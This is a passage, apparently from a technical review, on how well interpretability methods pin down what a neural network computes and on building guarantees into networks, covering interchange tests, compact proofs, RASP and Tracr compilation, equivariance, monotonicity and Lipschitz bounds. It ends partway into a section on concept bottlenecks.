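Incompatible explanations can pass the same tests even without elaborate maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Their first example computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program could compute it as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". The two methods use different intermediate variables but always give the same answer.

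The network had two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate programs and found perfect matches for both, with 159 ways to assign the programs' variables to neurons. They also searched in the other direction, first for circuits that compute XOR by themselves and then for logic gates that fit each circuit's activations. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 interpretations each.

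As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of assignments of programs to neurons rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid assignment of a program to neurons, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on more logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the numbers, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

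Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they propose the same program in different places, so their totals include some conflicts that might not matter to a developer who only wants to know which program runs. They acknowledge that large models trained on rich data might behave differently. But they found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so greater size alone did not remove the problem.

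Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that uniqueness may not matter. Physicists use the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics interchangeably because both make the same predictions, even though they describe different underlying quantities. This reasoning works for someone who wants to predict or steer a network, but a developer who has specified one program and ruled out another learns little from a test that both pass.

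### Limits on the map, simplicity and new interventions

The obvious fix is to restrict the map, for instance to rotations or other linear maps. Restricting it to linear maps assumes that networks encode variables linearly, a hypothesis with considerable support in language models. But researchers have found small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, so a test limited to linear maps could miss a variable that the network uses.

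A linear map can also make a network appear to contain a variable that it doesn't compute. In the network with units p and q, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates, proportional to (p+q)/2 and (p−q)/2, which equal a+b and c. Suppose we replace the value of a+b on (1, 2, 3) with its value on (4, 5, 6), which is 9, and keep c at 3. Converting back gives p = 9+3 = 12, so the output is 12. The swap works equally well for every other pair of inputs, so the network passes the test perfectly even though it ignores q and never adds a and b separately. Deleting q leaves all the ordinary outputs the same but changes the result of this swap to 10.5.

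In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of problem in real language models. They proved that a linear map can make a property appear to control an output if one direction in the activations separates inputs by that property and another direction steers the output. The two directions need not be related in the network's ordinary computation. The proof also requires the groups of inputs to be well separated relative to the spread within each group. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations.

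Their most realistic case is two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. The sum 27+64 = 91 has a carry, while 18+11 = 29 does not, so moving "no carry" from the second sum into the first should give 81. Earlier work had found no rotation that made this intervention work. Sutter, Yao and colleagues allowed one extra linear adjustment in two dimensions and found a map that worked well. However, one of its directions separated sums with a carry from those without, and a perpendicular direction shifted the answer by ten. With both directions removed, the model still answered 98.8% of problems correctly, compared with 99.1% intact. A network can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this does not prove that the model didn't use these directions. But the researchers could also link the carry direction to shifts of other sizes, which no ordinary method of addition would need.

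Preferring simple explanations does not settle which computation a network carries out either. Researchers working on probes tried for years to weigh accuracy against complexity but did not agree on a principled rule. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account. Developers can make networks sparse so that circuits are easier to find, but they would still have to rule out rival interpretations.

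Testing a map on interventions that were not used to fit it is more informative. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested their non-linear maps on names that had not appeared in training, interchange-intervention accuracy was low. The maps had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of finding a variable that the model uses for any name. Geiger and colleagues argue that a useful explanation should predict what a system does on new inputs and after further learning. They accept that even the strange maps show implementation in a minimal sense, but do not expect them to be good explanations. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would answer correctly on altered versions of a task.

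Testing on new inputs cannot expose every false match, because the swap in the p and q network works for all numbers. An internal specification therefore needs to state which maps are allowed, which new inputs the interchanges must cover, and what should happen when someone removes the supposed variable. These details matter more if developers train networks to pass interchange tests.

### Proving performance from an explanation

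A proof can set a stricter standard for explanations, because it must account for everything the explanation leaves out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of how a network works to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. The paper studies 151 very small transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights, trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

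In these networks, the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by 1, so the largest usually gets most of the weight. The head then copies what it attends to into the output.

Each proof consists of a program C that calculates a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights, and a mathematical argument that C never overstates the accuracy of any network with this architecture. Running C on a particular network then proves a bound for that network. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations C needs.

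The brute-force method runs the network on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million, and gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of the network. A shorter proof uses the structure of the attention head. Gross and colleagues showed that the network must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. For [10, 25, 40, 17], these include [10, 10, 40, 17] and [25, 25, 40, 17]. Even shorter proofs also use the finding that attention barely depends on the last number, so C can treat many cases together by assuming the worst one.

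| Proof | Average accuracy guaranteed | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
| Check the simpler sequences | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Also group cases using the explanation | 70.2% | about 2 million |

The proof assumes that whatever the explanation leaves out takes the values that would hurt accuracy most, so a mistaken explanation gives a weak bound but never a false one. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of the same length, bounds were tighter for networks that more closely fitted a simplified description of attention. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade an explanation's accuracy and simplicity.

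However, the theorem concerns only accuracy, which is a property of the outputs. The evidence that the network uses the proposed algorithm is indirect and depends on how much the explanation shortens the proof without weakening the bound. A developer with an internal specification would still have to show that no rival explanation does as well.

The main technical obstacle is that small errors compound. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the network's matrices separately, the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. Later work applied the method to networks that learn group operations, the combination rules studied in abstract algebra. For these networks, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. But someone still had to write a proof by hand for each model and task.

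*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to automate this step using a crosscoder, a second network that learns one dictionary of features for many layers. Let ε_l be the bound on the error at layer l, K_l the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and r_l the error that the dictionary adds there. Then

ε_l = K_l · ε_{l−1} + r_l.

If each layer could triple an error, one made in the first layer could grow about 59,000-fold over the next ten layers. With current crosscoders, the method gives useful bounds for single layers of a 33-million-parameter language model, but not for the whole model.

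Other researchers have proved narrower statements about larger models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) bounds the difference between layers of language models such as GPT-2 and the more readable networks that researchers substitute for them. The bounds cover a whole region of inputs around a sentence, including versions that use synonyms. Retraining one substitute for GPT-2 with verification in mind cut the proven bound on its error by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20 throughout the region. Existing verifiers cannot handle the full model, so Ladner and Althoff checked each layer separately.

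## Putting hand-written programs into a network

Interchange tests are difficult partly because researchers must find a program's variables in an already trained network. A developer who writes the program first and then translates it into weights avoids that search, because the translation determines where each variable is stored.

### A programming language for transformers

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. A RASP program starts with two sequences, the input's tokens and their positions, and builds new sequences of the same length from them.

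An elementwise operation computes a value at each position from other values at that position, for example writing 1 wherever the token is an opening bracket. It corresponds to a feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer that processes each position separately. The programmer combines values from different positions with `select` and `aggregate`, which together correspond to an attention head. `select` compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition. For each position, `aggregate` then averages the values at the positions marked for it. RASP has no loops that run longer on longer inputs, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

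Weiss and colleagues wrote a program that checks two independent types of bracket. Cut down to one type, it computes the Nested rule from the bracket task:

```
so_far     = select(indices, indices, <=)
opens      = aggregate(so_far, indicator(tokens == "("))
closes     = aggregate(so_far, indicator(tokens == ")"))
balance    = opens - closes
went_below = aggregate(select_all, indicator(balance < 0)) > 0
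ends_level = aggregate(select_last, balance == 0)
answer     = ends_level and not went_below
```

On the string `())(`, the first four lines give:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` |
| Positions selected | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| `opens` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| `closes` | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| `balance` | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |

Multiplying each balance by its position gives the heights 1, 0, −1 and 0, but the program needs only the signs. The balance ends at zero but is negative at the third symbol, so the program rejects the string. Deleting `and not went_below` turns the program into Equal-Count, so the developer can choose between the rules without finding a training string on which they differ.

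A program also shows how large a transformer needs to be. The program for two types of bracket needs two layers and three attention heads. When Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the sizes given by their programs, using only the correct outputs, most reached at least 99.5% accuracy. Some learned attention patterns close to the program's, but others used a different method. For sorting, the program uses two layers, but one-layer networks did as well as two-layer ones. The one-layer networks seem to have exploited the small alphabet by counting each symbol instead of comparing symbols with one another. The researchers then retrained networks on three of the harder tasks, adding a loss for departing from the program's attention patterns. These networks reached over 99% accuracy and appeared to learn the patterns as well.

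### From program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler of the same name that automates the translation. The compiler turns the program into a graph of operations and works out which values each operation can produce. It then builds a small attention or feed-forward block for each operation and arranges the blocks in layers. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream, the list of numbers at each position that every layer reads from and adds to.

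One of their examples computes the fraction of symbols so far that are "x", the same calculation as `opens` but for a different symbol. On the input x, a, c, x, a feed-forward layer writes 1, 0, 0, 1 into one dimension. The next attention layer averages these values over the positions so far and writes 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 into a second dimension. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, and the other 12 encode the input.

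The attention layer has to give equal weight to the selected positions and none to the rest. The softmax function computes these weights by exponentiating each position's score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Tracr multiplies the scores by 100, so the unselected positions get almost no weight. At the third symbol, each of the first three symbols gets a weight of 1/3.

Some programs need the number of selected positions, w, instead of a fraction, which takes one more step. The head attends to a marker at the start of the input as well as to the selected positions, so the marker's weight is x = 1/(1+w). A feed-forward layer then computes w = 1/x − 1. If two positions are selected, x is 1/3 and w is 2.

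Tracr's transformers are simpler than real ones. They lack layer normalisation, which rescales the activations in most language models, and they cannot represent a computation that merely makes some next words more likely than others. Lindner and colleagues built them to test interpretability tools on networks whose mechanism is known, and they doubt that anyone will compile a full language model.

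They also found that a compiled mechanism can change during later training. They compressed a compiled sorting network into fewer dimensions by training one matrix, freezing all other weights and penalizing differences from the original's output at every layer. The network still sorted almost perfectly, but it now seemed to store each item's target position as a single number, whereas the original had a separate dimension for every possible position. This change would matter to a developer whose monitoring tool reads the original dimensions, but not to one who requires only that the network compute a target position.

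### Grafting programs into language models

Developers can also add compiled circuits to a language model that someone else has trained. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) does this for addition, subtraction and multiplication. The main difficulty is normalisation, which multiplies a stored number by an unknown factor that can vary more than 250-fold. Sah's circuits store a reference value r next to each number x. Normalisation multiplies both by the same factor λ, so they can recover x/r by dividing λx by λr.

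Sah placed the circuits in extra dimensions of the residual stream, without gradient training. On six-digit arithmetic, a 3-billion-parameter Granite model answered 99.2% of problems correctly and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered all of them correctly. When fine-tuned on 12,800 examples instead, the same models scored 42% and 62%. The grafted models also passed Sah's tests for loss of ability on language benchmarks.

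Other projects have compiled whole processors and a file system into Qwen models, according to *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026). A developer can also supply the program as part of the input instead of putting it in the weights. For example, *Loom* (2026) describes a seven-layer transformer, built by Tzamos, whose weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level code that web browsers run.

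### From trained network to readable code

All of these methods need someone to write the program. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) learned the program through training instead, restricting the transformer so that they could convert the result into Python. Each variable has its own part of the residual stream. An attention head reads one variable each for its query, key and value, and matches queries to keys by a learned rule. A feed-forward layer acts as a lookup table.

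Gradient descent works by small adjustments, so it can't directly train an all-or-nothing choice such as "read variable 2". Friedman and colleagues therefore trained a probability for each option. They lowered a temperature setting during training to bring the choices closer to all-or-nothing, then kept the most probable option at the end.

On five of seven small tasks, including sorting and checking brackets, the best programs were more than 99% accurate. The inputs had at most eight tokens, or sixteen for brackets. On a practical task, finding the names of people, places and organisations in news reports, the method scored 76.1 on F1, which combines precision with the share of names found. A standard transformer scored 70.5, and giving each word its most common label scored 66.2.

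But standard transformers did better on most of the small tasks, and led by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues attribute this mainly to the training procedure, because for many tasks they could write a perfect program by hand that training failed to find. Readable code also isn't always easy to understand. One sorting program was about 300 lines long, and part of it looked for a 1 near the start of the answer and a 4 later on.

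The accuracy figures were also flattering, because they counted individual output tokens. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, retrained such programs and counted complete answers as well:

| Task | Tokens correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Count each symbol's occurrences | 100% | 100% |
| Check one type of bracket | 99.9% | 98.6% |
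| Rank symbols by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Add two numbers | 75.1% | 2.7% |

Even the program with the perfect score in the first row made a mistake. Given seven copies of the symbol 4, it counted seven but answered six, because no training example had needed the answer seven and the program had no label for it. Lee and colleagues found the cause by reading the code. After they added examples with larger counts, all five retrained models were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs.

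Reading the code was less helpful for the task of ranking by frequency, where the programs had over 2,000 lines. Lee and colleagues could explain particular errors but not the whole algorithm. Forcing the choices to become discrete also lowered accuracy. At one point in training, an addition network got 90.5% of answers right, but the program extracted from it got only 14.2%.

More recent work converts ordinary transformers into programs, without restricting them during training. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate the network into a program in a version of RASP, then delete the parts that have little effect on the answers. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character, this reduced the program from 16 million lines to three.

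The method worked on small networks that could handle inputs longer than those in training, but failed on networks that couldn't. The successes included all the networks for algorithmic tasks and those for nine of 14 formal languages. One network, trained on brackets nested up to four deep, averages the opening and closing brackets so far and compares the two, much as the hand-written program does. Huang and colleagues count a translation as successful if it matches the network on at least 90% of inputs.

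### Programs that call learned parts

A developer may know how to program only part of a task. Adding two numbers is easy to program, but recognising handwritten digits is not. A neurosymbolic program combines ordinary code with neural networks, which handle the parts that are hard to program. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Chaudhuri, 2025), a handbook chapter, also covers systems that search for the code itself in a language the developer has chosen.

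One such system, NEAR, fills the gaps in a partly written program with neural networks and trains them to estimate how well a finished version could do. It found a short rule that classifies one laboratory mouse as sniffing another if the two are close together or have similar accelerations. The rule was 87% accurate, compared with 89% for a neural network.

Suppose a developer has pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. In an example from the DebugML research blog, the digits can be 0, 1 or 2, and a network gives these probabilities:

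| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Second image | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The label says that the sum is 3, which could be 1+2 or 2+1. The program gives this sum a probability of

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45.

Training adjusts the network to raise this number. The number increases at a rate of 0.7 with the first image's probability of being a 1, but at a rate of only 0.1 with its probability of being a 2. The network therefore learns to read the first image as a 1, although nobody labelled it.

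This calculation sends the gradient through the program, which works if every step is differentiable or if the developer replaces hard branches with smooth approximations. Otherwise, the developer needs a training method that doesn't differentiate the program. DebugML's method, ISED, samples some pairs of digits, runs the program on them and builds an approximate formula from the results. Sampling (1, 2), (1, 0) and (2, 1) gives the right probability for a sum of 3, but gives 0.12 instead of 0.13 for a sum of 1 because the sample didn't include (0, 1).

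ISED read handwritten formulas with 97.3% accuracy, slightly better than a system that differentiates through the program. ISED also works with code that calls GPT-4, but its accuracy was only 8% when it learned from sums of 16 digits with 1,600 samples per training step. A third approach, distillation, trains a network first and then looks for a program that imitates it.

The program specifies the intermediate variables only as far as the labels can distinguish them. Suppose a network classifies the digits in a pair of images and the program adds them. If the network classifies every image of the digit d as f(d), then pairs showing d twice require 2f(d) = 2d, so f(d) must equal d. But if the program outputs only whether the sum is even, a network that classifies every 1 as a 3 still fits all the labels.

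Guarantees about the code still hold, but they don't extend to the network's computation. The addition is always exact, but the answer is wrong if the network misreads a digit. Some guarantees hold whatever the network does. Suppose a program switches a heater off above 25 degrees and otherwise follows a network's advice. A verifier can prove that the heater is never on above 25 degrees without assuming anything about the advice. With distillation, by contrast, Chaudhuri notes that the proofs cover only the final program, not the network it imitates.

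### The bitter lesson

The best-known objection to building knowledge into AI systems is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton argued that researchers on chess, Go, speech and vision had repeatedly built their own understanding into their systems. He wrote that this helped at first, but that general methods of search and learning did better as computation became cheaper. The wide performance gap between Friedman's restricted transformers and standard ones fits this pattern.

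One reply is that Sutton's argument is about which methods perform best, but a developer with an internal specification also wants to know how the system works. Losing two percentage points may be worthwhile for a readable rule about mice, but losing fifty rarely is. Another reply is that some tasks have a known, exact algorithm that more training data cannot improve, and Sah's arithmetic circuits are good evidence for this. However, a language model can also call a calculator, so this argument supports using hand-written programs more strongly than it supports putting them into weights.

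The most important change since 2019 is that language models can now write the programs, so the programs can improve as general methods do. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write, in a single reply and without running any code, the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout. Astra's three networks scored 514, 550 and 307, in line with an earlier result from researchers at MIT.

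The networks work like compiled programs. In the MIT example, only 815 of the 20,486 weights were nonzero. Two language models independently translated a Breakout network into Python that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The code predicts where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, ignoring the bricks. Plain Python programs written by the same models scored higher than the networks those models wrote, so for now a developer who only wants to play Breakout has little reason to use a network.

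Goworek and colleagues also asked Astra for networks that recognise handwritten digits, a task with no obvious program to compile. The networks averaged 49.6% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82.0%, and ordinary training of a network of the same size gave 96.7%. Easier programming therefore helps little with tasks like this one. Sutton's argument still holds for them, and the neurosymbolic approach leaves them to training.

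## Guarantees built into the architecture

Developers can sometimes build partial knowledge of a task into a network's architecture and leave the rest to training. For example, nobody can write a complete program for recognising handwritten digits, but developers know that a 7 is still a 7 after it moves two pixels to the right.

A network for the bracket task could turn each symbol into a list of numbers, add the lists together and compute its answer from the total. The strings `()` and `)(` have the same total, so the network gives them the same answer whatever its weights are. It can therefore compute Equal-Count but not Nested. This is a hard constraint, because training cannot reach the functions that the architecture rules out.

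A soft constraint leaves every function available but makes some less likely. The developer could instead keep an ordinary transformer and add a penalty to the loss whenever shuffling a string changes the answer. This would push the network towards Equal-Count, but enough examples like `)(`, marked as false, could still teach it Nested. The penalty also applies only to strings the developer shuffles during training. An optimiser's bias towards certain solutions is also a soft constraint.

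### Symmetry

Write g·x for the result of applying a transformation g, such as a shift, to an input x. A function f is equivariant if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every input and every transformation in a chosen set. If a network marks the edges in a photograph, for example, moving the photograph should move the marks by the same amount. Invariance is the special case in which the output stays the same, as the label of a digit should.

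Convolutional layers are equivariant to shifts because they use the same weights at every position. Take a layer that reads a row of numbers and computes out(i) = 1·x(i−1) + 2·x(i) + 3·x(i+1):

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 15, 10, 5, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 15, 10, 5, 0 |

To see why this always works, write ψ(k) for the weight on the number k places to the right, so that out(i) = Σⱼ x(j)·ψ(j−i). Shifting the input by t places replaces x(j) with x(j−t). Substituting k = j−t gives

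Σⱼ x(j−t)·ψ(j−i) = Σₖ x(k)·ψ(k−(i−t)) = out(i−t),

which is the old output moved t places along. The proof depends on the weights being a function of the distance j−i alone. A layer with a separate weight for every pair of positions could learn the same pattern but wouldn't have to, and for a row of 100 numbers it would have 10,000 weights instead of three. Applying max(0, u) at every position preserves equivariance, so a stack of these layers is equivariant too.

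An ordinary convolution is not equivariant to rotation. A filter that responds to vertical edges stops responding to them when the picture makes a quarter turn. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, extended the method from shifts to other groups. A group is a set of transformations that contains the inverse of each member and the combination of any two. Instead of only shifting the filter, their first layer applies every transformation g in the group to it:

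out(g) = Σ_y x(y)·ψ(g⁻¹y)

To handle both shifts and quarter turns, the layer applies each filter in four orientations, producing four maps. A quarter turn of the picture turns each map and moves it to the next position in the cycle of four. A similar substitution proves that this holds for every input. If the label shouldn't depend on orientation, a final step can average over the four maps.

These proofs assume an infinite grid. In a real image, part of the picture can move past the edge, so Cohen and Welling claim equivariance only up to edge effects. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) identifies a further problem with shifts of less than a pixel. Operations such as max(0, u) can create detail too fine for the pixel grid, and this detail then distorts the coarser pattern. The distortion breaks equivariance even in networks designed to have it.

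Handling rotations by any angle in three dimensions requires different layers, because applying max(0, u) to each coordinate of a vector can give a different result before a rotation than after it. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) gives a simple example in two dimensions. A half turn takes (1, 1) to (−1, −1), which the layer turns into (0, 0), but applying the layer first and then rotating gives (−1, −1). Networks for molecules avoid this by multiplying the whole vector by a number that rotation does not affect.

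### Outputs that never fall

A lender may want a credit score that never falls when an applicant's income rises and everything else stays the same. A network has this property, called monotonicity, if it has no negative weights and its activation functions never decrease. For example, a unit might compute u = 2·income + 3·savings − 4 and output max(0, u). Raising income cannot lower u, so it cannot lower the unit's output. The same is true of every unit in the layer, so the inputs to the next layer all rise or stay the same, and so on through each layer to the score.

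If an input such as debt should lower the score, the developer can flip its sign before passing it to the network. To keep the weights from becoming negative, training can adjust an unrestricted number v while the network uses v² as the weight.

The soft alternative is to penalise the network whenever a higher income lowers the score of a training example. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) points out that such penalties enforce monotonicity only on data like the training data. An applicant with an unusual combination of income and debts could still score lower after a pay rise.

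The hard constraint can exclude functions the developer wanted to keep. With non-negative weights and max(0, u) in every layer, the score is a convex function of income, so each extra pound adds at least as much as the one before. The score therefore cannot rise and then level off. Sartor and colleagues solve this by alternating max(0, u) with its mirror image, min(0, u). For example, max(0, 1 + min(0, x)) is 0 at x = −2, 0.5 at x = −0.5, and 1 for every positive x. They proved that three such hidden layers are enough to match any non-decreasing function on any finite set of points. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) describes another solution, in which the network computes several monotone branches and outputs the smallest result.

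### Bounded sensitivity

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number K such that

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs, where ‖·‖ measures the size of a difference. It limits how much any change in the input can affect the output. The bounds for successive layers multiply, so three layers that each have a bound of 2 have a combined bound of 8. A change of 0.01 in the input can then change the output by at most 0.08.

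The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can greatly overstate a network's sensitivity. Suppose one layer turns (x, y) into (2x, y/2) and the next turns (x, y) into (x/2, 2y). Each has a Lipschitz constant of 2, which gives a combined bound of 4. But the second layer undoes the first, so the network's true constant is 1.

Researchers use these bounds mainly to protect classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that flip the answer. If the class scores have a Lipschitz constant of at most L and the winning class leads by a margin m, no change smaller than m/(√2·L) can alter the prediction. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on one photograph. The standard network had a margin of 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 to the image removed it. A network with a constant of 1 was guaranteed to keep its answer for changes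 of up to about 0.24. The guarantee covers only stability, so it can also hold for a wrong answer.

A developer can enforce the bound by dividing each weight matrix by the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. Penalties, by contrast, bring the weights close to the limit without ensuring that they meet it, as Brau and colleagues note. Even with a hard limit, the guarantee is proved for exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and others found exploitable flaws in one certification program. In one demonstration, the program certified a model as robust on 98.42% of test images, even though adversarial examples existed within the supposedly safe distance.

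Transformers are harder to bound because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Attention multiplies quantities that each depend on the input, so the effect of a small change grows with the size of the input. The function x² has the same problem. Adding 0.1 to x changes the result by 0.21 at x = 1 but by 20.01 at x = 100.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, rescaled the attention scores, removed the normalisation layers and limited the weight matrices after every training step. A small transformer with a bound below 2 did well on Shakespeare's text. The results for 145-million-parameter models on internet text were much less encouraging:

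| Limit on the weights | Lipschitz bound | Tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Tight | 10 | 21.2% |
| Loose | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| None (standard model) | none | 39.4% |

The loosely limited model also needed four times as much training text as the standard one. A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless as a guarantee, though the model is probably far less sensitive than that. Its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard model. In their October 2026 review, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified distances comparable to those of convolutional networks.

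### What a guarantee says about the algorithm

A guarantee about the function rules out every algorithm that violates it, but usually leaves many others. For example, monotonicity can guarantee that a credit score never falls as income rises, but a network that gives everyone the same score also meets that guarantee, so monotonicity doesn't even show that the network uses income.

How much the developer learns about the internals depends on how the architecture achieves the guarantee. Take any image classifier h and write r for a quarter turn. Averaging its outputs over the four orientations gives

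f(x) = ¼ · [h(x) + h(r·x) + h(r²·x) + h(r³·x)].

Rotating the image by 90 degrees only reorders the four terms, so f is exactly invariant to quarter turns, and would be even if h were a lookup table. Lippmann and Hamprecht also describe networks that first rotate each input to a standard orientation, which gives an exact guarantee without restricting the main network.

If we build the property into each layer, we know more about how the network computes. In a network with non-negative weights, every hidden unit is monotone, as is the output, so no unit can become more active as income falls. In a convolutional layer, every detector has identical copies at all positions.

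*Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (Esteves, 2020) discusses a theorem by Kondor and Trivedi that a network is equivariant to a group if and only if it has a convolutional structure. The averaged classifier has this structure because its four copies of h share their weights, which makes them a simple convolution over rotations. The structure determines how the copies relate to one another but leaves open what each one computes, so it doesn't fully determine the algorithm.

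Suppose Kumar and colleagues had given the copy of the skull network only each point's height and distance from the centre line, but not which side the point was on. The copy could not have handled the two sides of the face separately, but changing a weight could still have altered the eyes and the mouth together.

All three guarantees also require a precise mathematical description of the property. Such a description exists for "rotating the molecule rotates the forces", but nobody has found one for "be honest".

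### Whether built-in symmetry pays at scale

Sutton's bitter lesson suggests that large networks can learn symmetries from data. The best-known example in its favour is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, included a module that respected rotations and shifts by design. AlphaFold 3's developers found this constraint unnecessary and removed it to simplify the architecture. Instead, they trained the system on randomly rotated molecules, a technique called data augmentation. A leading system can therefore do without the constraint, but AlphaFold 3 differed from its predecessor in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show what the constraint would have added.

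*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends et al., 2024) reports a more controlled comparison between an ordinary transformer and one equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts. Both were trained to predict how solid objects move and collide. The equivariant transformer had about half the loss of the ordinary one at all amounts of training computation tested, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. Its lead was larger when data was limited, but data augmentation closed that gap when the ordinary transformer trained on the same examples thousands of times.

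The factor of two may overstate the practical benefit. Brehmer and colleagues measured computation by a theoretical count of operations, and runs with equal counts differed by up to tenfold in training time, partly because their equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently. By their fitted formula, ten times the computation would cut the ordinary transformer's loss by a factor of about 1.85, which would almost cancel the advantage.

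Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found an advantage that grew with scale. They trained networks on up to 34 million examples to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. The loss fell roughly in proportion to C^(−γ), where C is the amount of computation, and γ depended on the architecture:

| How the network represents geometry | γ | Loss left after a tenfold increase in computation |
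|---|---|---|
| No rotation constraint | 0.14 | 72% |
| Vectors | 0.17 | 67% |
| Distances and angles | 0.26 | 56% |
| Higher-order geometric quantities | 0.40 | 40% |

Measuring training time instead of operations gave a similar ranking. However, γ depends on more than symmetry. The network that uses distances and angles has simpler geometric features than the one with vectors but scales better, perhaps because each of its messages combines information about four atoms. Varying a single architecture gives better evidence, and allowing higher-order quantities in it also improved γ.

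Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tested a soft constraint by penalising the unconstrained network for errors on five rotated copies of each molecule. This left γ unchanged and made training take six times as much compute.

In more recent work, Lippmann and Hamprecht report that networks with built-in symmetry can improve faster as data are added, while augmentation can give better accuracy when data are scarce. They call the evidence conflicting and advise against general rules in either direction. The advantage of built-in symmetry seems to depend on the task and the architecture it is compared with. Both scaling studies also used far less computation than the largest models do.

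All of these comparisons measure average performance, but a guarantee has to hold for every input. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) reports that, in experiments with small models, augmentation over all rotations closed the gap in task performance but never produced exact equivariance. If a network is exactly equivariant, testing a molecule in one orientation covers every other orientation, because any error rotates with the molecule. A network that learned the symmetry from examples has to be tested in other orientations too.

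A developer can restore exactness for a finite set of rotations by averaging the trained network's outputs over them. *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) did this on a toy task, labelling points in a ring according to a repeating pattern of petals. With averaging, an augmented network matched the equivariant one exactly, because both were then doing the same calculation.

Adly also built in the wrong symmetry, averaging over rotations that did not line up with the petals. This network needed more data than one with no constraint. The study was small and exploratory, but the harm is easy to explain. Training can overcome a mistaken penalty if the data contradict it strongly enough, but no number of examples can teach a network that adds up its symbols to distinguish `)(` from `()`.

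## Networks built from readable parts

Symmetry, monotonicity and bounded sensitivity do not determine what a network's hidden units represent. Developers have tried to make these units readable in two ways. A concept bottleneck forces the network to compute its answer from properties that people named in advance. Weight sparsity removes most of the network's connections so that a person can trace the rest.

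### Answers computed from named concepts

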